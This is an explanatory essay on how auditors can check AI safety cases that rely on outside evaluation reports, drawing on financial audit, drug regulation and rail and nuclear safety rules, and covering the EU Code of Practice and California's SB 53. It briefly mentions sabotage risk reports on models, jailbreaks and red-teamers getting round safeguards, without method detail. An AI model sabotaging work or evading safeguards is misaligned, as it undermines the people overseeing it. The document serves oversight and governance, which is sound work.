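# Auditing AI safety cases that rely on outside evaluation reports

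## Safety cases, system cards and outside evaluation reports

A safety case is a document that argues, in explicit steps and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the rail, petrochemical, aerospace and defence industries have since adopted it. In some of these industries, a regulator must approve the case before anyone may build or run a plant. Over the past few years, AI companies and governments have begun to use the method for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision.

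In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. They write for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and they concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct case for such a system, though the form is clear enough. For example, a developer might claim that Model M, as the public will use it, cannot give serious help to a science graduate who wants to make a biological weapon. The evidence is a set of scores on laboratory-planning tasks and a report by outside specialists who spent three weeks trying to get such help from the model. The argument is roughly that amateurs fail at certain known steps, Model M fails at those steps too, and the specialists tried harder than a real amateur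 would, so the model would give an amateur little help. Without the argument, a reader could not see how the developer got from the evidence to the conclusion.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds scope as a fourth component, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Its worked sketch is an "inability" case, like the one for Model M. The sketch sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, and the case lapses once improvements to the model use up a stated safety margin. The evidence includes a risk identification report, an evaluation report and a report by external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, so the method relies on other people's documents from the start. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer. The system counts as unsafe until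 the case shows otherwise, so a reference that doesn't lead to evidence counts against the claim it was meant to support.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have dropped much of the method. Aerospace engineers build a case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning, while AI developers mostly argue, at release, that testing found nothing alarming. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The criticism is especially relevant to citation. A case based on tests done just before release depends almost entirely on the test reports, so one bad reference weakens it more than it would weaken a case backed by years of design records.

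### System cards and risk reports

Most of what the public can read about a model's safety is in its system card (some developers call it a model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), malicious instructions hidden in web pages, the treatment of users under 18, and the controls on OpenAI's own use of the model. It also covers a robustness test run with Gray Swan, an outside firm that builds tools for attacking AI systems. OpenAI draws conclusions throughout, but system cards are not required to combine their conclusions into one argument for an overall claim, so even when the evidence is good, readers may have to work out what it is meant to support.

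A risk report is a developer's document that argues how large a given risk from its models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its policy for handling catastrophic risk, commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Each must cover all of the company's public models and some internal ones, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. Anthropic also commits to assessing the risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. This is close to a safety case, and *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* described the company's 2025 pilot report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. However, Anthropic could conclude in a risk report that the risk is significant and that it will go ahead anyway, but a safety case with that conclusion would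 have failed.

Both documents come from the company with the most to gain from a favourable reading. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is why there is interest in bringing in outside evaluators.

### What outside evaluators produce

An external evaluation report is a report on a model or its safeguards written by a body other than the developer. These reports cover quite different kinds of work, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classifies them most usefully. The Forum is an industry body, and its paper describes what member companies do or have considered doing but doesn't claim to set a standard.

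In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor checks the developer's work. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests or check whether a test measures what it should. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure only knowledge of microbiology, not the ability to make a weapon. The assessor can also examine the whole chain of reasoning from results to conclusion, which the Forum calls a holistic review. One example is the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, assessed whether Anthropic's argument about sabotage by its own models held up.

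In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own methods to test the model or its safeguards directly. AISI's trials of Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, appear to be an example. Anthropic reported them in July 2026 alongside five of its own evaluations.

A safety case can easily cite one kind of report as if it were the other. A holistic review may contain no new measurements of the model, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a reviewer working from documents sees the intended design, which may differ from the one in operation. A robustness report does contain new measurements, but it does not show whether the developer's own tests were sound, and its value depends heavily on the testers' skill. So if a developer cites "independent evaluation" in support of a test score, but the evaluator only read the developer's write-up of that score, the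 citation is wrong even if the evaluator is reputable.

The Forum lists a further function, supplementation, in which outside specialists design tests for the developer's internal use. Even when this work is excellent, it is part of the developer's own assessment, so also counting it as an outside check in a safety case counts the same evidence twice.

### Four ways to use an outside report

If the outside specialists in the Model M example wrote a forty-page report dated 3 May, the developer could use it in the safety case in four ways.

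| Form | Wording in the case | What a reader can check from the case alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The full report, in an appendix | The specialists' methods, results and caveats, and whether they support the claim |
| Summary with a pointer | "The specialists got usable help on 2 of 20 tasks (report of 3 May, section 4)." | Whether that finding, if accurate, supports the claim |
| Citation without a summary | "On outside testing, see the specialists' report of 3 May." | Only that the developer has named a document |
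| Bare statement | "Outside specialists tested Model M before release." | Nothing |

Reproducing an outside evaluation report in full gives a reader the most information, though even a complete report leaves out the transcripts and logs behind it. Developers sometimes quote part of the report instead. *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, includes a judgement of the model's cyber abilities written in the first person by AISI. A quotation preserves the evaluator's wording, but whoever is quoting chooses the passage.

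Summaries of outside testing are common in system cards, and their level of detail varies a good deal. In the contents pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, testing by AISI starts on page 117, testing by Apollo Research on page 119 and testing by Andon Labs on page 120, and the next topic starts on page 121, so the three outside bodies get four pages in total. The executive summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has an even shorter summary, a line in which Anthropic writes that METR's testing produced findings "consistent with this assessment". That line shows which way the result pointed, but the reader has to look further to learn what METR tested and how close the result came to pointing the other way.

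A citation without a summary is better than it looks in the table if the reader can get the document, because the reader can then check everything in the report. But the reader still doesn't know how the developer interpreted it. A forty-page report can support a claim on page 5 and undercut it on page 30, and the reader can't tell which passage the developer had in mind.

A statement about outside testing can be true but misleading if it omits details. When OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI had been unable to test properly whether the final configuration of the safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that it did. A reader told only that "AISI tested the safeguards" would not know which configuration AISI had managed to test.

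### Why developers cite instead of reproducing

Length is probably the most common reason for summarizing outside reports instead of including them in full. Adding three full reports to a system card that already runs past 120 pages would make it harder to read. But whoever writes the summary decides which caveats to keep, and the reader cannot see the ones left out. Copied results can also become outdated. OpenAI corrected some of the health-related test results in the Astra card nineteen days after publication, so a safety case that copied the old figures would now be wrong. Linking has the opposite problem, because the linked page can change without anyone editing the safety case.

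Confidentiality is harder to dispute as a reason for withholding details, because a thorough report on how to break a model's safeguards is partly a manual for breaking them. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy among its grounds for redacting a risk report. But an outside reader cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph hides dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, but admits that the reason will often be very general.

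The third reason, which is somewhat to the developer's credit, is that a separate document keeps the evaluator's words apart from the developer's. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, each as a separate document. This makes disagreement more likely to survive, because a developer summarising a review of its own work has a strong incentive to soften criticism. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, METR wrote that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI might speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

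Separate documents also have drawbacks. Someone has to match them up, and can match the wrong versions. For example, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one for the version of 11 February and another for a version it received on 3 March. Publishing separately also does not guarantee that evaluators can write what they want. In its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text, and added that no other report on its site had needed such approval.

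### Who is reading

Whether a reader can check a reference depends on what that reader is allowed to see, and three kinds of reader matter here.

A member of the public has the published version of the case, with its redactions, and whatever the evaluator has chosen or been permitted to publish. A regulator may be able to demand the documents behind the case, though how much it can demand varies between laws. Under a licensing regime, it can also withhold permission until it is satisfied. Buhl and colleagues point out that if the case is not fully public, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the regulator reviewed it well, so they suggest that regulators publish their review guidance and explain individual decisions.

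A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement may see nearly everything but can disclose only some of it. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer receives the risk report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. The reviewer must protect confidential details but may otherwise publish what it likes, including criticism of Anthropic. The policy also asks for the reviewer's opinion on whether the public redactions were reasonable. This is an improvement on having only the developer's account of the redacted parts, but the public still can't check those parts itself.

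Whether a claim has a usable citation can therefore depend on who is reading it. A reviewer who holds confidential annex C can follow the citation "See confidential annex C, section 2", but a member of the public can't, and so has only a bare statement.

### Self-contained and self-standing records

A self-standing record is one that a competent reviewer with a stated level of access can check from the text and the documents it names, without asking its authors to fill gaps. A self-contained record holds all its evidence. Hardly any safety case for a frontier model could be self-contained, and the reasons for citing other documents make that a poor requirement. The next section turns the definition of a self-standing record into a test.

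How much a developer appends to a record doesn't determine whether anyone can check it. A developer could append every page of the specialists' report on Model M but leave out which version of the model they tested. The record would look complete, but nobody could check it. Another developer could append nothing and still have a checkable record by naming each document and passage exactly and saying who may see them.

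The condition about not asking the authors is the demanding one, because good reviews usually involve such questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers, and Anthropic expects to spend time answering reviewers' follow-up questions. Those conversations surely improve reviews. But when a reviewer settles a doubt in a call with the developer, the next reader won't find the answer in the file unless somebody writes it down. An auditor has to decide whether a safety case whose evidence is in other people's documents can still be checked from the record alone, and what the file must contain before anyone signs it off.

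## When a record that points to other documents can still be audited

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. Their files constantly refer to contracts, bank letters and other firms' papers, and someone who took no part in the audit must be able to check the file later. In the United States, the governing rule is *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The file must hold enough for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An amended edition that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps this test.

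The PCAOB defines an experienced auditor as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, also asks for practical experience and says this person can come from inside or outside the firm. These definitions determine how much a file can leave unsaid. Auditors don't have to explain what an invoice is, but they do have to explain their own reasoning. HKICPA's *Audit Documentation*, the Hong Kong edition of the international standard ISA 230, requires the file to cover the significant professional judgements behind each conclusion.

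Under AS 1215, auditors must list every significant finding in a completion document. They can either explain each finding in full or point to other papers, as long as the document and those papers together give a reviewer a thorough understanding of the finding. This condition is very close to the definition of a self-standing record.

The standard also requires persuasive evidence if auditors discover, after closing the file, that it doesn't show whether they carried out a procedure. An oral explanation alone isn't enough, though it can clarify something already in writing. The same distinction works well for safety cases. A reviewer can phone Model M's developer to ask what a column heading means. But if the reviewer asks whether the specialists tested the release version and the developer says yes, the reviewer still needs a document showing that they did.

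The analogy is limited because AS 1215 governs the auditors' own file, which shareholders never see. Its intended readers, such as supervisors, inspectors and successor auditors, can all get the papers. Some readers of safety cases have much less access, so the audit test must be supplemented with lessons from fields that have dealt with missing, changing and secret documents. Together, these fields suggest five criteria. A reference passes if the cited document is identified, fixed, obtainable by the case's intended reader, and sufficient for the claim, and if someone is accountable for relying on it.

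### Identifying and fixing the document

US government agencies can turn a private technical standard into law by citing it, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, a rule can require pressure vessels to meet an engineering society's code without printing the code. The manufacturer has to find the code elsewhere, so the regulations are strict about the citation. *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (1982), a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the citation to give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and to explain where and how readers can examine and get copies.

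That still identifies only a whole document. US drug regulation is more specific about drug master files, which are confidential files, often about manufacturing, that suppliers submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the rule on these files, which FindLaw reproduces, any application that relies on one must cite the material by name, reference number, volume and page. Auditors sometimes have to be more precise still. Under AS 1215, when they test a sample of payments, their file should identify the items they looked at, for instance by check number. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be a list of the transcripts that a reviewer read.

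References that cover too much also cause trouble, though less obviously than vague ones. *Letters of Authorization*, an FDA presentation (Johnson, 2026), gives an invented example. A supplier's master file covers two factories, and a drug maker buys only from the first. The supplier's letter lets the drug maker refer to the file but doesn't specify which factory it uses. The FDA assumes that the drug maker uses everything in the file and rejects the application because nobody has inspected the second factory. A new letter that names only the first factory solves the problem.

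A developer could do the same thing by citing the whole of the specialists' report on Model M, including a chapter on a version with its refusals removed. A reviewer would have to treat the results in that chapter as part of the case until the developer explained why they didn't bear on the claim. (Perhaps they do bear on it, in which case the developer should say so.)

The reader must be able to find the right document, and that document must also stay the same. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits incorporation by reference to the edition that the government approved. If the engineering society reissues its code next year, the law still refers to the old edition until the agency acts. Without this rule, a private society could change the law by publishing a new edition. A developer that cites "the latest version" of an evaluator's report gives the evaluator similar power over the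 developer's safety case, because the evidence could change without anyone reconsidering the argument.

A reference fixed to one version goes out of date. By 1979, many federal rules cited old editions of standards while the agencies enforced newer ones. The Office of the Federal Register, which manages approvals for these references, concluded that the best remedy was to withdraw all existing approvals and make agencies apply again. Someone therefore has to be responsible for updating fixed references, and has to decide on each update rather than let a link change.

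Auditors handle this by closing the file. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described a recent change that gives auditors 14 days to assemble the file, down from 45. After that they can add documents but not remove any, and each addition must show its date, who prepared it and the reason for it. Web links are a weak point. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued a revised edition of its *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) solely to remove web addresses, because changes to other organisations' sites could undermine control over the document.

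By contrast, suppliers can revise their drug master files, but they must notify in writing everyone they have authorised to rely on the changed information. A safety case could reasonably do both, by citing a frozen version and getting the evaluator to promise notice of any correction. For example, when OpenAI corrected the Astra card, neither a frozen copy nor a link would have been enough on its own.

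### Who can get hold of it

US law expects incorporated material to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, but that term has proved hard to define. Petitioners asked for a definition in the proceedings that led to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). Under the resulting rule, set out in the eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?* (2014), an agency must explain how interested people can get the material, summarise it, and make sure that the Office has a copy. The summary requirement is worth borrowing for safety cases, because a reader who can't get a document can still learn what it is supposed to contain.

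Drug regulation permits an applicant to rely on evidence that it may never see. The FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains that a company that makes drug packaging, and might regard its materials as a trade secret, can put the details in a master file and write a letter authorising its customer to refer to them. The FDA can then read the file when it considers the customer's application, without the customer having to read it. This is defensible because the FDA makes the decision and has access to the evidence.

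The supplier must keep a complete list of who may refer to its file and to which parts. The FDA won't review the file without a letter of authorisation, and Johnson notes that the agency wants one even when the supplier and the applicant are the same company. A safety case with confidential annexes could include almost the same list, with a row for each annex naming the readers who may open it.

AI developers should be cautious about using this system as a precedent for two reasons. The first is that the FDA ordinarily doesn't approve master files or review them independently. It reads a file when an application relies on it. Depositing a file with the FDA is therefore not evidence that its contents are any good. Likewise, sending an evaluation report to a government institute is not evidence of the report's quality unless somebody there has read it with the relevant claim in mind.

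The FDA also restricts hidden files where it thinks the applicant needs to know what is in them. The FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* lets certain older biological products keep using master files. New biological licence applications generally can't use them for the drug substance itself, because the FDA expects the licence holder to know and control how it makes the product. A developer's knowledge of its own model seems closer to this case than to the packaging one. If an evaluator finds a way round Model M's safeguards and gives the details only to a regulator, the developer can't fix the fault, even though the regulator can judge the risk.

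Secrecy is not the only thing that keeps documents from readers. Investigators found that the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's guide for its nuclear inspectors, retells this and asks for references that are clearly identified and easily available to the people who use the case. That includes operators and maintenance staff as well as regulators. (ONR's own guidance shows how easily a reader could pick up the wrong document: ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) covers the same ground, so "ONR's safety case guide" could mean either.)

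### Whether the document covers the claim

A reader can have the right document and still be wrong about what it covers. Auditors who report on outsourced services have two standard ways of dealing with this. Suppose a company hires a payroll firm, which rents its servers from a hosting company. An auditor examines the payroll firm's controls and writes a service-organisation report, usually called a SOC report. Under the inclusive method, the report also describes the hosting company's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the hosting company does and which controls the payroll firm assumes the hosting company has, but the auditor doesn't test those controls.

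A carve-out is fine as long as the reader notices it. Someone who needs assurance about the servers has to get a separate report on the hosting company, check that it covers the same period, and see whether that report carves out another company. Outside evaluations of AI models leave things out in much the same way. The specialists who tested Model M might have assumed that the developer suspends users who repeatedly ask for dangerous material. Their report would then support a claim about the model combined with account suspensions, even if they never examined the suspensions.

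Railway engineers have a rule for such assumptions, and it is probably the most useful thing an AI safety case could take from another industry. Signalling systems are made of components that have their own safety cases, each with safety-related application conditions. For instance, a track sensor might be safe only if someone inspects it every six months. The case for the whole system must demonstrate that the system satisfies its components' conditions, according to *ASCE in the rail sector*, Adelard's brochure for safety-case software. If the system's builder can't satisfy a condition, it becomes a condition on the whole system, and the builder passes it on to the operator. The new edition of EN 50129, the European standard for signalling electronics, published as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), has a clause on dependencies between safety cases. Earlier editions called this part of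 the safety case "related safety cases".

This way, no condition gets lost between two documents. In the Model M example, the developer would have to show that it suspends accounts as the specialists assumed. If another company will sell access to the model, the developer would have to pass the condition on to that company. The railway standard is also meant to let authorities accept a generic product that many systems can use. One evaluation of a model could support the safety cases of many products in the same way, but each of those cases would have to address the conditions again for its own setting.

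Sufficiency also depends on including findings that the developer would prefer not to discuss. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions. ONR's guide reprints a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is a safety case that claims every hazard has been dealt with acceptably and refers the reader to a hazard log that shows a less straightforward position. The claim is wrong even if the log is accurate and correctly cited. ONR wants the top-level report to make sense on its own, so a reference to an outside report should come with the finding and any caveat serious enough to change a reader's mind.

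### Who answers for relying on it

When one firm audits a group of companies and another audits a subsidiary, US rules normally require the lead auditor to supervise the other firm's work and take responsibility for the whole opinion. The lead auditor can instead divide responsibility with the other firm under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*. This is uncommon, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor (2022). The standard was part of a set of changes meant to involve lead auditors more closely in other firms' work, which apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024 (Center for Audit Quality, CAQ 2024).

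A lead auditor that divides responsibility must disclose this in its report by naming the other firm and stating how much of the group that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the model wording, the opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the other firm qualified its opinion, the lead auditor should disclose that unless the matter is clearly trivial. The other firm must also confirm in writing that it is independent and holds the necessary licence, and state that it followed the PCAOB's standards.

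If the lead auditor isn't satisfied on these points, it can't just cite the report. It can do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign. The international standard on group audits, ISA 600, is stricter about responsibility. The group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion, and its report doesn't normally mention the other firm, so that readers don't think the responsibility is shared.

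Even a lead auditor that divides responsibility must make sure that someone checks how the subsidiary's accounts are combined with the group's. Two sets of accounts can each be correct and still produce a wrong total, for example if a sale from one company to the other is counted twice. In a safety case, someone must check how the model that the evaluator tested relates to the model that the claim is about. The evaluator often can't do this because it doesn't control what the developer releases.

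A developer cannot divide responsibility for its safety case with an evaluator. Its position is more like that of a nuclear plant operator than that of an auditor. ONR says that the operator remains legally responsible for an adequate safety case and must have the technical ability to understand and act on safety work that others produce. An independent reviewer, by contrast, can honestly write that it relied on the specialists' report without checking it. For both the developer and the reviewer, a named person should say what they read, what they checked and what they took on trust.

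### A citation that fails and one that passes

Suppose that the developer's first draft of the Model M safety case contains this sentence:

> Independent experts have confirmed that Model M does not pose a serious biological risk (see external testing report, available on request).

It reads smoothly, and a hurried reader might well accept it. But it fails all five criteria. A better version would be:

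> In three weeks of testing, outside specialists got usable help from Model M on 2 of 20 planning tasks. Neither task was one of the steps at which amateurs usually fail (we argue this in section 6). These results are from Firm H's *Red-Team Assessment of Model M* (report 17, version 1.2, 3 May, section 4, pages 14–19), and we have a copy on file. Firm H tested checkpoint M-31, the one we are releasing, with safeguards on. It assumed that we suspend accounts after repeated dangerous requests, and we show in section 7 that we do. It also warned that a longer test might have found more (page 30). The regulator and reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can get the full report from our safety office. The public version omits the task descriptions. Our head of biosecurity read the full report, compared the transcripts of the two successful tasks with Firm H's account of them, and is responsible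 for our decision to rely on the rest.

(A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training.)

| Criterion | First draft | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | "External testing report" could be any of several | Firm, title, number, section and pages |
| Fixed | No version or date, and no word on which model | Version 1.2, copy on file, checkpoint M-31 |
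| Obtainable | "On request", but by whom? | Says who can get the full report and what the public version omits |
| Sufficient | Usable help on 2 of 20 tasks doesn't confirm the absence of serious risk | Gives the result, the assumption behind it and the main caveat |
| Answered for | Nobody | The head of biosecurity, with what that person checked |

The rewritten version is much longer, though the developer could move most of the detail to a table at the back. It also makes a weaker claim, because it is hard to keep saying that experts have "confirmed" the absence of risk after writing down what the report found. The claim could still be wrong. A reviewer might give the two successful tasks more weight than the developer does, or think that three weeks was far too short. But the reviewer could now raise either objection based on the file, and the developer would have to answer it there.

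### Where the analogies break

Dividing responsibility between auditors works because both firms follow the PCAOB's standards and so share a way of measuring. If the subsidiary's accounts follow different accounting rules from the group's, one of the auditors must audit the conversion, and the lead auditor's report must say which one did. Nobody can convert one AI evaluator's results into another's this way. If Firm H reports usable help on 2 of 20 tasks and another firm reports it on 5 of 50, both rates are 10%, but the firms may have chosen tasks of different difficulty, made different numbers of attempts or used different definitions of "usable".

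The sufficiency criterion matters much more for AI safety cases than for financial audits. A clean audit opinion can be short because auditing standards specify much of what the auditor had to do. No such standards apply when an AI evaluator states that it found no cause for concern, so the safety case has to explain the evaluator's method or point to an explanation. Relying solely on the report, as a lead auditor can, is also riskier with AI evaluators, because they generally don't need a licence and no inspector reviews their files. There is also no exact counterpart to the experienced auditor. A reviewer of an AI safety case might know a lot about machine learning and very little about pathogens, so the case should state what expertise it expects of its readers.

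Models also change much faster than the things that other safety cases and audits describe. A company's annual accounts cover a year that has already ended. ONR normally expects a full periodic review of a nuclear site at least every ten years, and the 2018 edition of the railway standard remains in force alongside the new one until May 2029. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to a new risk report every three to six months, and METR reviewed two versions of one such report that were about three weeks apart. An outside report can easily be out of date by the time the evaluator finishes it.

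The railway standard allows the modified part of a system to comply with the new edition while the rest still complies with the old one, so evidence about the rest can remain useful. Reusing old evidence is much harder to justify for a model, because further training can change behaviour that the developer wasn't trying to change. There may be no unchanged part for the old report to cover. The developer would have to repeat some of the tests or give a specific reason to think the old results still hold.

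A drug company also has a strong reason to find a missing letter of authorisation, because it won't get its review without one. An AI developer, however, may be able to release its model with an annex missing, unless a law, a code of practice or its own policy requires the annex.

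## What laws, codes and company policies require to be attached or kept

As of December 2026, the most detailed rules on outside evaluation reports are in a European code that developers sign voluntarily. California has a binding law, but a developer can probably satisfy the part about outside evaluators in a sentence or two. Most of the other American measures start later or are voluntary, and companies have much discretion under their own policies.

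### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its powers now include requesting information, getting access to a model and having a model recalled. Developers can choose how to show that they comply. One way is to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which provides many of the details in this area. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

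The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Before placing such a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report's required contents make up most of a safety case. It has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also has to explain how the developer decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

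The evidence rules require the developer to give all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. It must describe each version it will release, including differences in safeguards and risks. It must also supply at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that it can't pick only favorable ones.

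Five samples won't reveal much about rare behaviour. If Model M gave usable help in 10% of attempts, five random samples would include no such attempt about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to add any transcripts that matter for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. But the developer decides which transcripts matter, at least at first.

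A Model Report can also refer to other reports that the developer has already given the AI Office. This is a sensible use of incorporation by reference, because the intended reader has the documents. But the Code doesn't require the developer to cite a page or version, so the AI Office could still have trouble finding the relevant passage.

### Outside reports under the Code

Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to include "any available reports" from the independent evaluators who tested the model for the risk assessment, and from outside parties that reviewed the signatory's security. A valid link to a report is enough. The signatory doesn't have to endorse what the reports say.

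The word "available" leaves a gap because the Code usually requires an outside evaluation, but its rules on these evaluations don't require the evaluator to write a report. If Firm H had presented its findings on Model M in a meeting and written nothing down, the developer would have no report to attach.

Confidentiality leaves a larger gap. The developer has to provide outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators must keep control over publication of their findings. These terms are reasonable protections for evaluators, but the developer usually helps write the contract that creates the obligations. If its contract with Firm H barred it from passing on the forty-page report, the developer could leave the report out of the Model Report and still follow Measure 7.4. It would have to give the relevant results, but the AI Office would read them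 in the developer's words. A reviewer who finds no outside report attached should therefore ask to see the confidentiality clause.

The developer must also tell the AI Office what access, time and other resources it gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators send this information themselves. Even a short account directly from Firm H would be useful, because the developer might not think to mention, for example, that the testing account stopped working for two days.

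Under the Code, evaluators also need expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security. They need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The specialists spent three weeks on Model M, which is only 15 business days and too short by that standard. The developer could argue that the method needed less time, but the safety case should contain that argument.

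### When a developer has no outside evaluator

A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two situations, and it must explain in the Model Report which one applies. (If it did use an evaluator, it must explain why it chose that one.)

One exception covers a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified the evaluators it found. It must then take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is a good rule, because missing evidence should make a safety case weaker. However, the Code doesn't specify how much weaker, so a developer could add a sentence about uncertainty without changing its conclusion.

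The other exception is for a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose the developer of Model M makes a smaller version, Model M Lite. The developer can skip the outside evaluation of Lite for a given risk if Lite scores no higher than Model M on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for Lite to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

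Model M can serve as the reference if the developer has finished the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and delivered the Model Report to the AI Office. The AI Office doesn't have to have approved the report, or even read it. If the developer misread Firm H's findings when it wrote the report on Model M, the mistake could carry over to Lite without any outsider looking at either claim. A model released before the Commission published the Code can also be a reference model, and it may never have had a Model Report. The Code rules out a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, but this exclusion only works if someone notices those grounds.

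When a developer relies on this kind of exemption, a reviewer should therefore read the outside evidence for the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Updates and who gets to read them

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training that changes what the model can do, new tools, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the signatory deliberately changes the model and plans to release the change, it must finish the new assessment and the update before release. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, so a reviewer should look for the reason an old outside report still applies.

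For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. These requirements clearly identify each version of the Model Report, but they don't cover the outside reports it links to. If Firm H quietly replaced the file behind a link, the evidence would change without the Model Report getting a new version number.

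The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It should normally have access by the time the model goes on the market, but it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk picture. This report doesn't have to include the outside evaluation reports, so for up to three weeks after release the AI Office could have the developer's argument without the outside evidence behind it.

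The public is entitled to much less. The European Commission's Code requires a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive material. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include or link to outside reports. When evaluators study a model after its release, the developer normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, provided the evaluators follow its disclosure procedure and meet a few other conditions.

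A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Keeping a description does not mean keeping the evaluator's report or the transcripts. The signatory must also keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment, but it can leave these records in different places until the AI Office asks for them, which is much looser than what financial auditors are used to.

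### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

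California law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where the disclosures go directly to regulators.

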